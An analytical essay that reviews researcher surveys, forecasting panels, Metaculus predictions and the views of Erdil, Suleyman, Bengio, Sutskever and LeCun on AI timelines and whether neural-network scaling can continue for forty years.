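The AI100 panel of 2026, which thinks scaling is reaching its limits, has only 12 members. Larger surveys of researchers and forecasters exist, but most are about when AI will reach some level of ability. None of those below covers whether neural networks will keep expanding for forty years, so their results are only indirect evidence for or against that claim.

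### AI Impacts: every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

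One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year when respondents thought the chance of each would reach 50%. The earlier dates for occupations come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

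| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. The review suggests that automating all labour also depends on companies deploying the machines, but the definition requires only that somebody could build them. AI Impacts finds the size of the gap unclear.

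The forecast date moves by half a century when the wording changes, so it can't be precise. The direction of change is more informative, since both dates have become earlier in each edition after 2022. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at these conferences.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count, a commercial system has to do two things:

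- outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

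The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it passes 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. The experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

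The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every 216 days, slightly slower than the 196.5 days of METR's trend since 2019. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, although METR's trend would reach that length in August 2027. So the typical expert expected progress to slow markedly within a few years.

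### AAAI and Cybernews: are current methods enough?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

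The Decoder reported the 76% result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the survey question covered all current approaches. The question also didn't specify a date, so someone who expects a new method next year could give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is impossible. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the ones on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people.

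In the section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. This survey result most directly challenges the idea that AI will keep advancing through the same methods. But it's unclear how to measure a percentage of techniques, and a neural network that calls a proof checker might meet the threshold. Most respondents to this section also work on reasoning, where symbolic methods have a long history.

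A smaller poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods without expecting a long wait for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 66% believed that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have held both views.

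### Metaculus

Anybody can enter and update forecasts on the website Metaculus. In a copy of the site's question about when the first general AI system will arrive, saved by Longterm Wiki on 15 March 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was September 2032. In Metaculus's list of questions from late July, the forecast was October 2032, and the forecast for a separate question on "weakly general" AI was August 2028.

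These dates are much earlier than the expert panels' dates, partly because the questions' criteria are easier to meet. The question on general AI requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car. A system could pass them all and still do accounting less well than a good accountant. Participants are also self-selected, and people who think AGI is near may be more interested in forecasting it.

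### What the answers imply about forty years

*Growth of the field* gets some support, although no question was directly about it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be as important as electricity, 24% that it will be as important as agriculture, and 11% that it will reach the highest level, alongside the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, which is hard to imagine without far more people using it.

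The surveys are much weaker evidence on whether AI will keep using neural networks. Most AAAI respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI, but they could be right even if neural networks last, because AGI could come from a new kind of neural network. It would be useful to ask respondents whether the best systems of 2066 will be trained neural networks.

A milestone date also doesn't show how fast the forecaster expects inputs to grow. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2042 may be counting on larger budgets, cheaper chips or a better algorithm that needs neither.

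A milestone date gives at most an average pace for *growth of capability* up to that date. A forecast of 2050 could mean 24 years of steady progress, or 20 years of stagnation and then a breakthrough. Nor does the date show what happens afterwards. If the Metaculus forecast of 2032 is right, more than thirty of the next forty years will come after general AI exists. AI might then do much of its own research, and progress could be far faster than today or stop at some limit. Early dates are therefore weak evidence for a long period of steady growth.

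### Erdil's case for two more decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, comes closer to a forecast of prolonged growth. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years ahead. His first argument extrapolates revenue:

1. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States.
2. Scaling that up to the world, and allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, gives about $20 trillion. AI that did all of this work might earn a similar amount.
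3. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.
4. But its annual rate of revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023. At that pace, the same growth would take about 250 years.

Erdil thinks the truth is in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. NVIDIA needed about seven more doublings. If the first took a year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, all seven would take 26 years. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

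NVIDIA's growth has not slowed yet. Fortune reported in August 2026 that quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $385 billion, whereas the straight line would have given about $280 billion. Six more quarters of data are too few to refute a twenty-year forecast, but so far the exponential has fit better than the straight line. For this reason, Erdil put the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

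His second argument is that automating all remote work should initially take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work.

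If GPU prices follow their trend for another 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second. That is roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains, using Erdil's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips provided 4×10^21 FLOP per second. The price assumption is reasonable, because conventional chips can probably improve enough. The brain estimate is much weaker, and similar comparisons have predicted dates poorly in the past.

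Erdil doubts that AI research could speed up by itself, because it also needs experiments and data. He still gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold within a decade. He expects growth to become explosive once AI has automated much of the economy. Over forty years, then, even this slow forecast has about twenty years of growth at a falling rate, followed by an acceleration.

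### Is a wall near?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in MIT Technology Review in 2026 that AI development won't stall soon. He thinks sceptics look at one obstacle at a time, such as slower progress in transistors or a shortage of data, while faster chips, faster memory and larger clusters multiply one another's effects. His argument is a good reason to expect rapid growth for a few more years, and it agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for 2030. It doesn't support expecting forty years of such growth, because larger clusters need larger budgets, which can't keep multiplying for that long.

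Bengio thinks a stall is possible but unlikely. His view differs more from Suleyman's over longer periods, although the two sound similar. If the chance of a lasting stall were 3% in any year, the chance of going forty years without one would be 0.97^40, or about 30%. Someone can therefore consistently think a stall is unlikely in the next few years but likely at some point before 2066.

Sutskever thinks the main way of making progress has already changed. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research now matters most again, though with much bigger computers. Scaling was a low-risk investment for companies because they knew that more data and compute would improve the result. But data for pre-training is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI.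 He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. They can do very well on difficult tests yet keep making the same simple mistake.

Sutskever expects progress to continue, with systems that learn as well as humans in 5 to 20 years. If he is right, progress should become less regular, because researchers can't schedule discoveries the way companies schedule new data centres. The smooth trends of the past few years would then be a less reliable guide to the future than they seem.

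LeCun goes further and argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. A large language model is trained on about as much text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison doesn't account for how much of the visual data is useful, and one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence.

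LeCun's alternative to language models is a system that learns from video to predict what will happen next, and plans by comparing the predicted results of different possible actions. It predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel. The system is also a trained neural network, and versions of it use transformers. If he is right about language models, much of the present investment is going into the wrong systems and capability may stall for a while, but researchers would still be training neural networks.

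### Interests and track records

All five have something to gain from their views. Suleyman's employer sells computing power and AI. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less compute than its largest rivals, so it would benefit if ideas became more important than scale. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops his alternative. In the month his essay came out, Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI agents. Bengio leads a nonprofit for safer AI, which can raise money more easily if donors expect AI to become powerful.

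Self-interest explains LeCun's opinion least, because he was already criticising language models while working for Meta, which was building them. Sutskever's change of mind suits his company, but he is also revising an approach he helped make famous.

Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may have seen better evidence, may have joined because they already expected fast progress, or may own shares whose value depends on it. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to establish which of these explains the difference.

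Forecasters without such a stake haven't necessarily done better. In the 2022 tournament that included forecasts of Cotra's inputs, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise of this size could be bad luck, but there has since been a smaller one in the same direction. In May 2026, before the survey had closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, close to what the panel had forecast for the end of the year.

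Todd found that the heads of AI companies have erred in the other direction, forecasting faster progress than occurred. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's forecasts were mostly far more cautious than those leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Actual progress may well fall between the two sets of forecasts.

AI improves fastest on benchmarks, because developers can train for them. An expert who was too pessimistic about mathematics contests could still be right about how long AI will take to outperform good professionals in every office job. If the same pessimism affects the panel's AGI dates, then 2050 is too late, and even more of the forty years would fall after the last event the panel forecast.
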